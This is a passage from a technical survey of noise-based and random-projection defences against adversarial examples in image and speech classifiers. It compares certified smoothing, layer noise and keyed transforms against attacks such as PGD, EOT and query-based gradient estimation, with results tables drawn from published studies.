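They applied this to a face detector with perturbations of length up to 0.5. For the median test image, the attacked box was guaranteed to overlap the clean one by at least 80%, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An attacker who moves fewer than half of the noisy outputs a long way can greatly shift their average but cannot move the centre outside this bound. This advantage matters less for unit-length embeddings, because no output can lie far from the others.

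### Noise after a random projection

A designer can combine the two defences by projecting the feature vector x to the sketch Ax, adding noise to the sketch, and taking a majority vote over the later layers' predictions on many noisy copies. The projection acts as an encoder whose Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of A. For a Gaussian projection from d = 10,000 dimensions to k = 100, this constant is about 11, so a certified radius of 0.64 in the sketch corresponds to only about 0.06 in the original feature space.

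Dividing A by 11 would make the Lipschitz constant 1, but it would also shrink the sketches of ordinary feature vectors, and the distances between their classes, by a factor of 11. To keep the same vote shares, the noise would have to be reduced from σ = 0.5 to 0.045, and the certified radius would again be about 0.06.

The small radius mostly reflects a real weakness of the projected model rather than an artefact of the conversion. Because A stretches its whole row space about tenfold, an attacker can produce any change of length 0.64 in the sketch with an input change of at most 0.07. In the running example, the sketch-space radius is about 0.1. Dividing it by 11 gives an input radius of 0.009, slightly less than the true distance to the boundary.

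In the running example, the certified radius is again about 0.01 when the noise is added before the projection. A becomes part of the base model, so a radius of 0.64 would apply directly to the feature vector, without the division, but A also stretches the noise. Noise with σ = 0.5 in the feature vector has a standard deviation of about 5 in every coordinate of the sketch, while the whole sketch of a unit vector has a length of about 1.

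Count-sketch does no better. Each of its singular values is the square root of the number of coordinates in one bucket. With 10,000 coordinates in 100 buckets, the fullest bucket typically holds about 125, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about 11. But the designer can find this constant exactly by counting the coordinates in the fullest bucket.

The sketch-space radius is enough by itself if the attacker can alter only the sketch. Kumar and Goldstein tested such a case with a model that reconstructs an image from 256 measurements made with a Gaussian matrix. Their certificate limits how much the reconstructed image can change when an attacker tampers with the measurements. The same radius would not apply to an attacker who alters the image before it is measured.

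### Projections fitted to the data

A projection fitted to the data, such as one from principal component analysis, can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without bringing the classes much closer together. If its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, it never increases the distance between two inputs, and it preserves most of the distance between typical ones. A random projection with rows of the same kind would shrink those distances to about a tenth.

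Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project inputs to such a low-dimensional subspace and apply smoothing there. They show that attacks on ordinary classifiers can succeed by perturbing inputs along directions that contribute nothing to accuracy. The projection removes those directions, so perturbations of any length along them have no effect. The certified region is therefore much longer in the removed directions than in the others.

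On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the certified regions had volumes orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier smoothing methods, but volume is a misleading measure of robustness in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 20 trillion. An attacker who can perturb the image in any direction will choose one inside the subspace the projection keeps, where removing the other directions does not increase the certified radius.

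As with any projection to fewer dimensions, changes along the removed directions also have no effect on the model's output. The designer must therefore assume that even a large change along them never alters the right answer. That assumption may be reasonable for typical images but false for an unusual one.

### Discarding noisy samples

Noise often produces feature vectors that no real input could have, and a designer may want to repair or discard them before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the certificate remains valid if a fixed rule moves each noisy vector to a nearby plausible one, because that rule is part of the base model. Discarding vectors and voting among the rest can make the certificate false.

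The share of noisy vectors that survive can change with the input, so the smoothing theorem does not control the vote share among survivors. Suppose the system discards nine out of ten noisy vectors and 90% of the survivors vote for class A. The theorem controls the probability that a noisy vector both survives and votes for A, which is only 9%.

In a one-dimensional example from the paper, σ = 1 and the system counts noisy values below −1 as votes for class 0, counts those above 1 as votes for class 1, and discards the rest. At the input −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found that predictions changed inside such radii in a published system that discards low-confidence votes.

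The remedy is to count discarded vectors in the total. In the example, 18.4% of all noisy values are accepted and assigned to class 0, and 13.6% are accepted and assigned to class 1. With these two shares, the more general formula for the radius gives exactly 0.1. The correction is unnecessary if the set of accepted vectors is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A system could therefore discard noisy feature vectors outside a fixed ball without this correction, but not those on which the classifier has low confidence.

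### Noise added at several stages

A model can also add noise at more than one stage. It might use a very noisy view of an image to select the important parts, then process those parts with less noise. The ordinary theorem does not cover this, because the attacker may influence the selection and so change what the second stage receives.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) solves the problem with a refined form of differential privacy. If stage i uses noise with standard deviation σ_i, the stages together give the same certified radius as a single stage with noise σ, where

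1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

For example, a first stage with σ₁ = 1 and a second with σ₂ = 0.58 together give the same guarantee as one-stage smoothing with σ = 0.5. If the final classifier gives 90% of its votes to one class, the certified radius is 0.64. The second stage can depend on the first stage's results in any way without reducing the radius.

The noise at each stage must still be measured relative to how far the attacker can move the vector it is added to. If a stage applies a map with Lipschitz constant L before adding noise σ_i, its noise therefore enters the formula as σ_i/L. Noise of 0.5 added after a Gaussian projection to 100 dimensions counts as only 0.045, but it counts in full after an orthogonal encoder or a projection fitted to the data, because both have L = 1.

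## Noisy layers without a certificate

Many noise defences have no theorem guaranteeing their robustness. Their designers add noise inside the network, run known attacks and infer robustness from the attacks' failure. But an attack can fail because the network is hard to fool or because the noise has made the network's gradients unreliable, and only the first protects against a better attack.

### Three designs

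Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, add Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during training and prediction. To classify an image, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) runs the network several times with new noise, adds up the class probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. About ten runs are enough for good accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 in the inner layers.

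Liu and colleagues tested RSE with the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for a short perturbation that changes the class, and adapted the attack to the randomisation. At an average perturbation length of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against an undefended network and about 20% against RSE. A network trained on adversarial examples did slightly better than RSE but took about ten times as long to train.

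Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the amount of noise. By default, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds noise to the weights of each layer. The noise has α times the standard deviation of those weights, and training adjusts α along with the weights. Ordinary training drives α close to zero, because noise makes the training data harder to fit. Rakin and colleagues therefore combine PNI with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. FGSM is the one-step gradient attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, and PGD takes seven steps here:

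| Training of the PNI network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with examples made without noise | 71.0% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, with examples made with noise | 84.9% | 54.5% | 45.9% |

The last version was 6.8 percentage points more accurate under PGD than adversarial training without PNI.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, also learn the noise but add it to the features at each layer. They report 4–7% more robustness against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

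### Two effects that a test can confuse

Noise during training can make the network itself less sensitive. For small noise with standard deviation σ, the training loss averaged over the noise is approximately the ordinary loss plus σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, so training favours networks whose loss has low curvature around the data. Liu and colleagues describe this as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, but that is only loosely true, because the Lipschitz constant bounds slope rather than curvature.

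A linear classifier with two classes shows the difference. With the usual logistic loss, the sum of second derivatives is p(1−p)|w|², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The penalty discourages a steep score, but it is about 25 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so it nearly disappears once the model classifies the training data confidently.

Noise at prediction time works differently because it can change the network's gradient from one run to the next. An attacker who computes a single gradient then follows a direction that depends partly on that run's noise. In the running example, noise on the feature vector changes the score w·x but not its gradient, which is always w, so the attacker still gets the exact gradient. In a deep network, noise also changes which ReLUs are active, which changes the gradient.

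RSE adds noise during both training and prediction. Without noise at prediction time, it is less accurate under weak attacks. With noise only at prediction time, its accuracy is about 20% even without an attack. These comparisons show that RSE needs noisy training to work at all, but they don't show how much of its apparent robustness comes from unreliable gradients.

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) isolate the training effect in *May the Noise be with you* by removing the noise before the network makes predictions. They train with Gaussian noise in the first layer, using an approximate formula for its effect on the class scores instead of random sampling. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, more training noise made the networks more robust to PGD but less accurate on clean images. The finished network is deterministic, so noisy gradients cannot explain the gain in robustness.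 The evidence is limited because the networks were small and were tested only against FGSM and PGD.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can deal with noisy gradients by averaging them. Against a network with noise at prediction time, EOT works as follows:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the permitted distance.
2. Draw T independent sets of noise and run the network once with each.
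3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for each run, and average the T gradients.
4. Take a small step in the direction of the average that increases the loss. If the result is too far from the original input, move it back to the permitted distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise each time.
6. Test the finished input on noise that the attack has not used.

The method works because the attacker wants to increase the average loss, and the average of the gradients estimates the gradient of that loss. As with fresh random matrices, averaging T gradients divides the random part by √T, so ten draws reduce it to about a third.

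*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used EOT to re-examine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Of the nine it tested that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on gradients that were misleading or unusable, sometimes because of randomness. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

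One of the defeated defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some neurons in each layer and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) per pixel value.

Another defence randomly resized each image and added a border of random width. Its designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. The designers had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though the test counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image in all ten runs.

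Adversarial training, which does not rely on randomness, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.031.

EOT requires T times as much computation per step, but slowing an attack is a poor defence. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Some attacks also avoid the extra computation. Arous and colleagues used their formula for the effect of first-layer noise to build a one-step attack that needs no sampling. On MNIST, a network with noise of 0.6 at prediction time was almost as vulnerable to this attack as one with no protection.

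### Parametric noise under EOT

*Obfuscated Gradients* also listed five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that do not use gradients work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger permitted perturbation does not make attacks more successful.

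The paper warned that its list of signs might be incomplete. Designers of later noise defences, including PNI and Learn2Perturb, still used it as a checklist and took the absence of these signs as evidence that the robustness was real.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that PNI passes the checklist but fails under EOT. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. Every network had adversarial training, so the only difference was the noise. The attacks took ten steps with five restarts and averaged 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table gives accuracies for PNI with one noise level per layer:

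| Network and largest pixel change | No attack: without noise | No attack: with PNI | PGD: without noise | PGD: with PNI | PGD with EOT: with PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.9% | 83.2% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.1% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 71.6% | 73.5% | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

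Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to raise accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Under EOT, the network with PNI is less accurate than the one without noise in every row. The same was true of all 16 combinations of network, noise type and perturbation limit that Popovic and colleagues tested, including versions with noise on the features instead of the weights.

One possible reason is that the noise also weakens the attack used during training. The network then learns from less damaging examples, which would explain why PNI raises accuracy on clean images and lowers it under a strong attack. This fits Rakin and colleagues' finding that when they made the training examples without noise, the learned noise was negligible in every layer but one.

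### Noise on the input and noise in every layer

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared noise defences against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They began with six defences that alter only the input. Three add Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise (Laplace noise produces large values more often than Gaussian noise). The other three compress the image by removing high frequencies, reducing the number of colour levels or keeping only the main components of a singular value decomposition (SVD).

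The table gives accuracies on adversarial CIFAR-10 images for a network that classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly. The three columns differ in the defence that the attacker assumed:

| Defence in use | Attacker assumed no defence | Attacker assumed Laplace noise | Attacker assumed the defence in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency compression | 93.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Fewer colour levels | 93.0% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
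| SVD compression | 93.1% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.5% | 23.8% | 51.5% |
| Uniform noise | 91.6% | 39.2% | 48.1% |
| Laplace noise | 91.4% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

All six defences look almost perfect against an attacker who ignores them. The attack stops as soon as it finds a misclassified image, and such images are unstable. Dziedzic and Krishnan measured how sharply the network's output curves around them and found values about ten times higher than around clean images. A little noise or compression therefore usually restores the right class.

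The attacker can prevent this by moving further into the wrong class, where the defence would need so much noise that the image would become unrecognisable. That is why an attack designed for Laplace noise also works against the other defences. It works better against Gaussian noise than the attack designed for Gaussian noise.

A test with an uninformed attacker can also rank defences in the wrong order. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh, 2019), the attacks targeted the undefended network, and noise on the input alone did better than three defences that perturbed the weights, with or without input noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan's adaptive tests of RSE, which they call RobustNet, gave the opposite result for layer noise. High robustness required noise in all layers, and noise on the input alone or in the inner layers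 alone was less effective.

### One noise draw or many

The attacks in the table above had only one adaptive step, which is why the three noise defences kept about half their accuracy. Dziedzic and Krishnan then let the attacker optimise over many noise draws, as many as the defender used. A defence that took a majority vote over many noisy copies fell to 0% accuracy, while one that answered from a single copy kept about 40% or more.

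The single-copy defence is probably no stronger. The C&W attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and here an attack succeeded if the most frequent answer was wrong. Suppose the attack stops when the correct class has 45% of the votes. The majority vote is then wrong almost every time, but a single noisy copy is still right 45% of the time. An attacker who wanted to fool nearly every copy could make the perturbation slightly larger.

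RSE held up better than noise on the input. Under a 40-step PGD attack on a ResNet-20 with 88% clean accuracy, using ten EOT draws per step reduced accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws added little. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that EOT gives the attacker only partly useful gradients. But accuracy would also level off if ten draws already gave a good average and the remaining robustness came from training with noise, and their experiment does not rule this out.

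Dziedzic and Krishnan also combined RSE with adversarial training. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination was more robust than adversarial training alone against C&W and PGD attacks that used EOT, and it beat PNI in most cases. This appears to contradict the result of Popovic and colleagues, but the noise level in RSE is tuned by hand, whereas PNI learns it. When Dziedzic and Krishnan had RSE learn its noise level during training, the level was usually too low and the network became much less robust. The two studies also used different datasets and networks, so the reason their results differ remains uncertain.

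### A benefit in speech recognition

Noise has also kept a measured benefit in speech recognition. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) add Gaussian noise to the audio, transcribe several noisy copies and combine the transcripts by voting on each word separately. Voting on whole sentences fails because 100 noisy copies typically produce 100 different transcripts.

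The attacks averaged 16 gradients per step and treated the speech-enhancement stage, which has no useful gradient, as if it left the audio unchanged. Against the best model, an attacker needed perturbations ten times as large to make the system transcribe even part of a chosen sentence. For attacks meant only to garble the transcript, the word error rate was 30% to 50% lower than without the defence.

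The loss in ordinary accuracy was small once the model had trained on noise. DeepSpeech2, one of the two speech models tested, had a word error rate of 9.7% on clean audio. Adding noise of 0.02 raised it to only 12% with noise training and a vote over 16 transcripts, compared with 63% without these measures. No certificate supports these results, so a stronger attack could still reduce the benefit.

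More recent evaluations, such as Xia and colleagues' 2026 tests of vision-language encoders, do not always report attacks that average gradients over the noise.

### Why accurate noisy models hide less

A designer wants the model to give the same correct answer for every noise draw, but the closer training comes to this, the less the noise hinders an attacker. If the scores and gradients near an input are nearly the same for every draw, an attacker learns almost as much from one draw as from many. Any remaining robustness then comes from the trained network and would be there without noise at prediction time.

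Gao and colleagues make this argument for random changes to the input in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They also found that many such defences have too little randomness to stop ordinary PGD, so an attacker may not need EOT. A failed EOT attack is weak evidence by itself, because something other than the noise may have stopped it.

If the answers do vary, the attacker can try again, as with fresh random matrices. Average accuracy does not reflect this. If an adversarial image fools a system in 10% of runs, the system's average accuracy on that image is 90%, but an attacker who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues raise this problem in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) and recommend avoiding randomness in white-box defences where possible.

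Whether a single success matters depends on the application. One accepted forgery may be enough to open an account, whereas a spammer needs most messages to get through. The ten-out-of-ten rule in *Obfuscated Gradients* demands a lot of the attacker. For a system that allows retries, a better test is whether any attempt succeeds.

### What noise costs a query attacker

An attacker without access to the model's gradients has to estimate them from the model's outputs. Noise can make this much slower, because the attacker has to detect small changes in a fluctuating score.

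Suppose two inputs have true scores that differ by D, and each answer contains independent noise with standard deviation t. If the attacker submits each input n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of t√(2/n). To identify the higher score with about 98% confidence, that standard deviation must be no more than D/2, which requires n = 8(t/D)². The comparison therefore takes 16(t/D)² queries in total, compared with two without noise. With t = 0.1 and D = 0.01, that is 1,600 queries.

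The attack always takes a finite amount of work, so noise slows it but does not limit it. The attacker can also reduce this work by testing larger changes, since D grows with the size of the change.

The running example shows how much this matters. The system adds noise of σ = 0.1 to each feature and returns the score, which therefore has noise of t = 0.1. The attacker draws a random Gaussian probe u with standard deviation h in each coordinate and asks for the scores of x + u and x − u. The attacker then multiplies u by the difference between the scores and adds the result to a running total, which gradually turns towards w. The noise multiplies the number of queries by 1 + t²/(2h²). The table gives the number needed for a cosine of 0.5 with w, which is enough to flip the true score with a step of 0.2:

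| Size of the probe per coordinate, h | Length of the probe | Factor due to the noise | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, no noise | – | 1 | 6,700 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 51 | 340,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 33 million |

When the probes are as large as the defender's noise, the noise adds only 50% to the attacker's work. In a linear model, nothing prevents the attacker from using even larger probes. In a real network, large probes can be misleading because the score may behave differently far from x than near it. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the gradient changes around x. Training on noise tends to smooth the network, which may make large probes more useful to the attacker.

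Qin and colleagues studied this defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). They also find that the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's probes determines how well the defence works, even when attackers average repeated answers. They fine-tune the model on noisy inputs so it tolerates more noise without losing much accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to hidden layers instead in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The calculation above still applies, with t as the noise that reaches the final score.

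Noise strong enough to hinder the attacker can also make honest users' answers wrong. In the running example, a single noisy copy misclassifies x 16% of the time. Averaging the scores of 100 copies almost eliminates these errors, but it also reduces t from 0.1 to 0.01. With probes of 0.01 per coordinate, the attacker then needs 10,000 queries instead of 340,000, because the defender has already done most of the averaging.

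Some attackers see only the class, not the score. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested one attack of this kind, the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original in small random steps while keeping it misclassified. RSE gives inconsistent answers near the boundary between classes, and only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began. They then repeated the search until every image in a batch had a misclassified starting point, but the attack still did not defeat RSE in 25,000 steps.

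The attack did not repeat its queries, however. Dziedzic and Krishnan note that testing each direction several times would partly solve the problem but require a few times as many queries. The number of repetitions needed rises steeply close to the boundary. To establish with 98% confidence that the wrong class has the majority, the attacker needs about 400 repetitions if that class appears in 55% of answers and about 10,000 if it appears in 51%.

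The failure of this attack also shows why the five warning signs miss noise defences. One sign is that gradient-free attacks outperform white-box attacks, but this may not appear because noise weakens both.

Noise can still be worthwhile for a service that charges for queries or limits them, because the attacker needs extra queries. But a query limit does not stop an attacker who can train a similar model and run EOT on it without using the service. The designer would then have to test whether the resulting adversarial inputs also fool the real system.

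## Random projections built into trained networks

Designers have built random projections into trained networks in several ways, and accuracy under attack often rises by tens of percentage points. But none of the main tests of the five designs below used an attack computed against the random matrix that made the final prediction, or one that averaged gradients over many draws, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. The theory predicts that a perturbation chosen without the matrix passes through it almost intact, that a known compressing matrix amplifies an attack, and that a fresh matrix defeats an attack computed on one draw but not one computed on the average.

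### One network trained on many projections

*Training Robust Models Using Random Projection* (Nguyen, Erfani and colleagues, 2016) uses random matrices to enlarge a training set. (This is not the Nguyen who studied noise in hidden layers.) Each matrix mixes the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit into 784 new numbers, without compressing them. The matrices stay fixed once drawn. A single network trains on every version of every image, including the original, with an extra input that identifies the version. To classify a new image, the network averages its predictions for all the versions.

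The attacker knew neither the network nor the matrices. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate network on the other half of the data, took one gradient step against it and gave the resulting images to the defended network. The table gives accuracies for perturbations of 10% and 20% of the image's length:

| Defended network | No attack | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 97.3% | 82.4% | 45.6% |
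| Dropout (randomly switching off neurons in training) | 97.9% | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Ten separate networks, one per projection | 97.4% | 87.3% | 49.3% |
| One network, 10 projections | 97.9% | 90.2% | 67.2% |
| One network, 20 projections | 97.9% | 91.0% | 69.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that projection makes the perturbation less effective by changing its direction. But the same matrix changes the directions of the images and of the boundaries between classes. With 784 output dimensions, projection typically changes the length of a perturbation by about 2.5% and has little effect on its angle to a boundary. The results at the larger perturbation support this, since the ten separate networks use both projections and voting but are only four points more accurate than a plain network.

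Most of the gain at that size therefore comes from training one network on all the versions. This may work like other forms of data augmentation, which discourage a network from relying on accidental details. The experiment included no other method of making ten versions of each image, so it cannot show whether random matrices have any advantage over the alternatives.

Projection had a much larger effect on classifiers built from decision trees. A perturbation of only 1% reduced the accuracy of gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, from 96.9% to 60.4%. With one projection, accuracy under the same attack was 95.5%. A tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, and many background pixels in MNIST are exactly zero, so a tiny change can probably push them across a threshold. After projection, each number is a signed sum of about 260 pixels, and a tiny change to the image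 rarely matters. If this explanation is right, random noise might also reduce the accuracy of the original trees, but the experiment on trees did not include it.

### Voting over compressed images

*Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* presents two designs. RP-Ensemble keeps an ordinary pre-trained network and adds several new ones, each trained on images compressed by its own fixed Gaussian matrix. It then sums the class probabilities of all the networks. RP-Regularizer uses projections only during training, in a penalty on the length of the loss gradient.

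The attacks had full knowledge of the pre-trained network but ignored the defence. These are the MNIST accuracies for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, with the smallest projection size for RP-Ensemble and the strongest of the regulariser's settings against PGD:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 99.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 29.0% |
| RP-Ensemble, 6 projections | 97.7% | 59.7% | 53.7% | 92.1% |
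| RP-Ensemble, 15 projections | 97.5% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 93.1% |
| RP-Regularizer | 97.5% | 69.1% | 52.4% | 92.0% |

Some of this gain would occur without any projection, because an attack is usually weaker against a network it didn't target. In the 2016 experiment, the largest perturbation reduced accuracy to 24.5% on the network it targeted and to 45.6% on a plain network trained separately. RP-Ensemble needed a similar control, with new networks trained on uncompressed images.

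The benefit of extra projections also has a simple explanation, which is that they dilute the output of the pre-trained network, the one the attack fools. That network supplies one of seven sets of probabilities when there are six projections and one of sixteen when there are fifteen. Dilution should also lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the pre-trained network is much more accurate on clean images than the compressed networks are. Going from 3 to 12 projections of the smaller size did lower clean accuracy, from 67.9% to 61.9%, while raising accuracy under the C&W attack from 48.5% to 56.1%. The pre-trained network had 76.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

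Adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on adversarial examples made against the pre-trained network kept 81.7% to 83.4% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. On MNIST they did well against the attack they had trained on but often failed against others. For example, a network trained on PGD examples correctly classified 99.0% of PGD images but 44.6% of FGSM images. RP-Ensemble's accuracy was more even across attacks. All these tests used examples made against the same pre-trained network, so they don't measure how the defended models would perform against attacks designed for them.

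Such an attack would be straightforward against RP-Ensemble because the matrices are fixed and the system is differentiable from end to end, so a white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the summed probabilities. A known compressing matrix should make this easier, although the later layers learn from the sketches and may partly compensate for the amplification.

In one version of RP-Regularizer, the projection appears to contribute almost nothing. This version projects the gradient with a Gaussian matrix and penalises the squared length of the result. Such a matrix preserves squared length on average, so the penalty is on average the same as penalising the gradient directly, which others had already done. The second version measures the gradient at projected images and gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the regulariser reduced clean accuracy by about 20 points, to 57%, and accuracy under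 the C&W attack was 54% to 56%.

### Transforms with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, rely openly on secrecy. They assume the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the general form of the defence, but not the key or the system's internal values. Each of several channels transforms the image using its own key and passes the result to its own classifier. The system then sums the classifiers' scores. The keys stay the same in training and use, so each classifier can adapt to its transform.

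The design allows random projections, but the experiments used simpler transforms. One shuffles the pixels. Another uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to express an image as a sum of waves, flips the signs of some wave coefficients in a secret pattern, and converts the result back into an image. Shuffling and sign flips preserve lengths exactly, so they neither amplify a perturbation nor erase any part of it. The experiments therefore tested secrecy and voting but not compression.

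Shuffling all the pixels destroys the local patterns that image networks depend on. With 25 channels, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 61%, compared with 79% for an ordinary network. Flipping signs within limited frequency bands was much less harmful:

| System on CIFAR-10 | No attack | C&W, ℓ2 version | C&W, fewest pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret sign flips, 3 classifiers | 78.8% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
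| Secret sign flips, 15 classifiers | 80.8% | 79.1% | 76.7% |
| Coefficients set to zero, 3 classifiers | 78.9% | 76.7% | 72.9% |

The system in the last row serves as a control because it deleted the coefficients in three fixed frequency bands, leaving no secret pattern for an attacker to discover. It still did almost as well as the keyed system with the same number of classifiers. In these tests, therefore, secrecy accounted for only about a point, and most of the gain came from something else.

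That source is probably the weakness of C&W examples, which lie just past the boundary between classes. Deleting frequencies resembles the image compression that Dziedzic and Krishnan tested, which worked well only against attackers who did not account for it.

An attacker who lacks the key can still draw many other keys, train a classifier for each and attack the classifiers' average prediction. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) describes such an attack on a detector whose key is a secret random subset of features. The same attack would be a suitable test of the keyed channels, since the attacker there has the training data. An attacker who can query the system could also estimate its gradient from its scores without learning any key. Taran and colleagues leave attacks without gradients to future work.

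They also acknowledge that an attacker who discovers the keys, or replaces the keyed steps with a differentiable approximation, could attack the whole system, so they deny the attacker access to internal values.

### Random filters in the first layer

Random Projection Filters (RPF) come closest to a projection with fresh randomness. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023) replaces some of the filters in a convolutional layer with Gaussian ones. Each filter computes an inner product with each small patch of the image. In the paper's ResNet-18, 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer are random and 16 are trained. The system redraws the random filters, so even a white-box attacker cannot know which ones it will use next.

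The method combines random filters with adversarial training. For each batch of images, it draws one set of filters, runs PGD against it, then draws a second set and trains the network with it on the perturbed images. The evaluation also attacks one draw and predicts with another. An attack on a single draw usually fails in such a test, even though averaging over many draws would defeat the defence.

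All the networks in the next table were adversarially trained. The additive version follows Random Self-Ensemble, and the multiplicative version multiplies features by random numbers centred on 1. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard benchmark that runs four attacks in sequence.

| Randomness | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: no attack | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
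|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 55.8% | 28.7% | 24.5% |
| Additive noise | 81.2% | 57.6% | 62.3% | 53.3% | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| Multiplicative noise | 83.2% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| RPF | 83.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% | 56.9% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, RPF adds nine points, but multiplicative noise alone adds seven, leaving less than two for the projection. RPF's advantage over multiplicative noise is larger on CIFAR-100, at nearly five points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with RPF kept 55.4% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with changes of up to 4/255, compared with 39.2% for adversarial training alone.

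Dong and Xu explain the results with an extension of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, in which enough random filters approximately preserve the geometry of the inputs. Like the lemma, their theorem applies to inputs chosen without regard to the filters. It may explain why the network stays accurate on clean images, but a map that preserves distances also preserves the perturbation. With the usual three-by-three filters, this design also expands each patch of a colour image instead of compressing it, from 27 numbers to 48.

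The paper's ablations also suggest that geometry is not the main cause. When only a tenth of the filters (about six) were random, accuracy under PGD was still 58.3%, so two thirds of the gain remained. Six filters are too few to preserve the geometry of 27-number patches. The design also uses a stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the trained filters in the first layer. With ordinary weight decay, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 64.4% to 60.0%, below both noise baselines.

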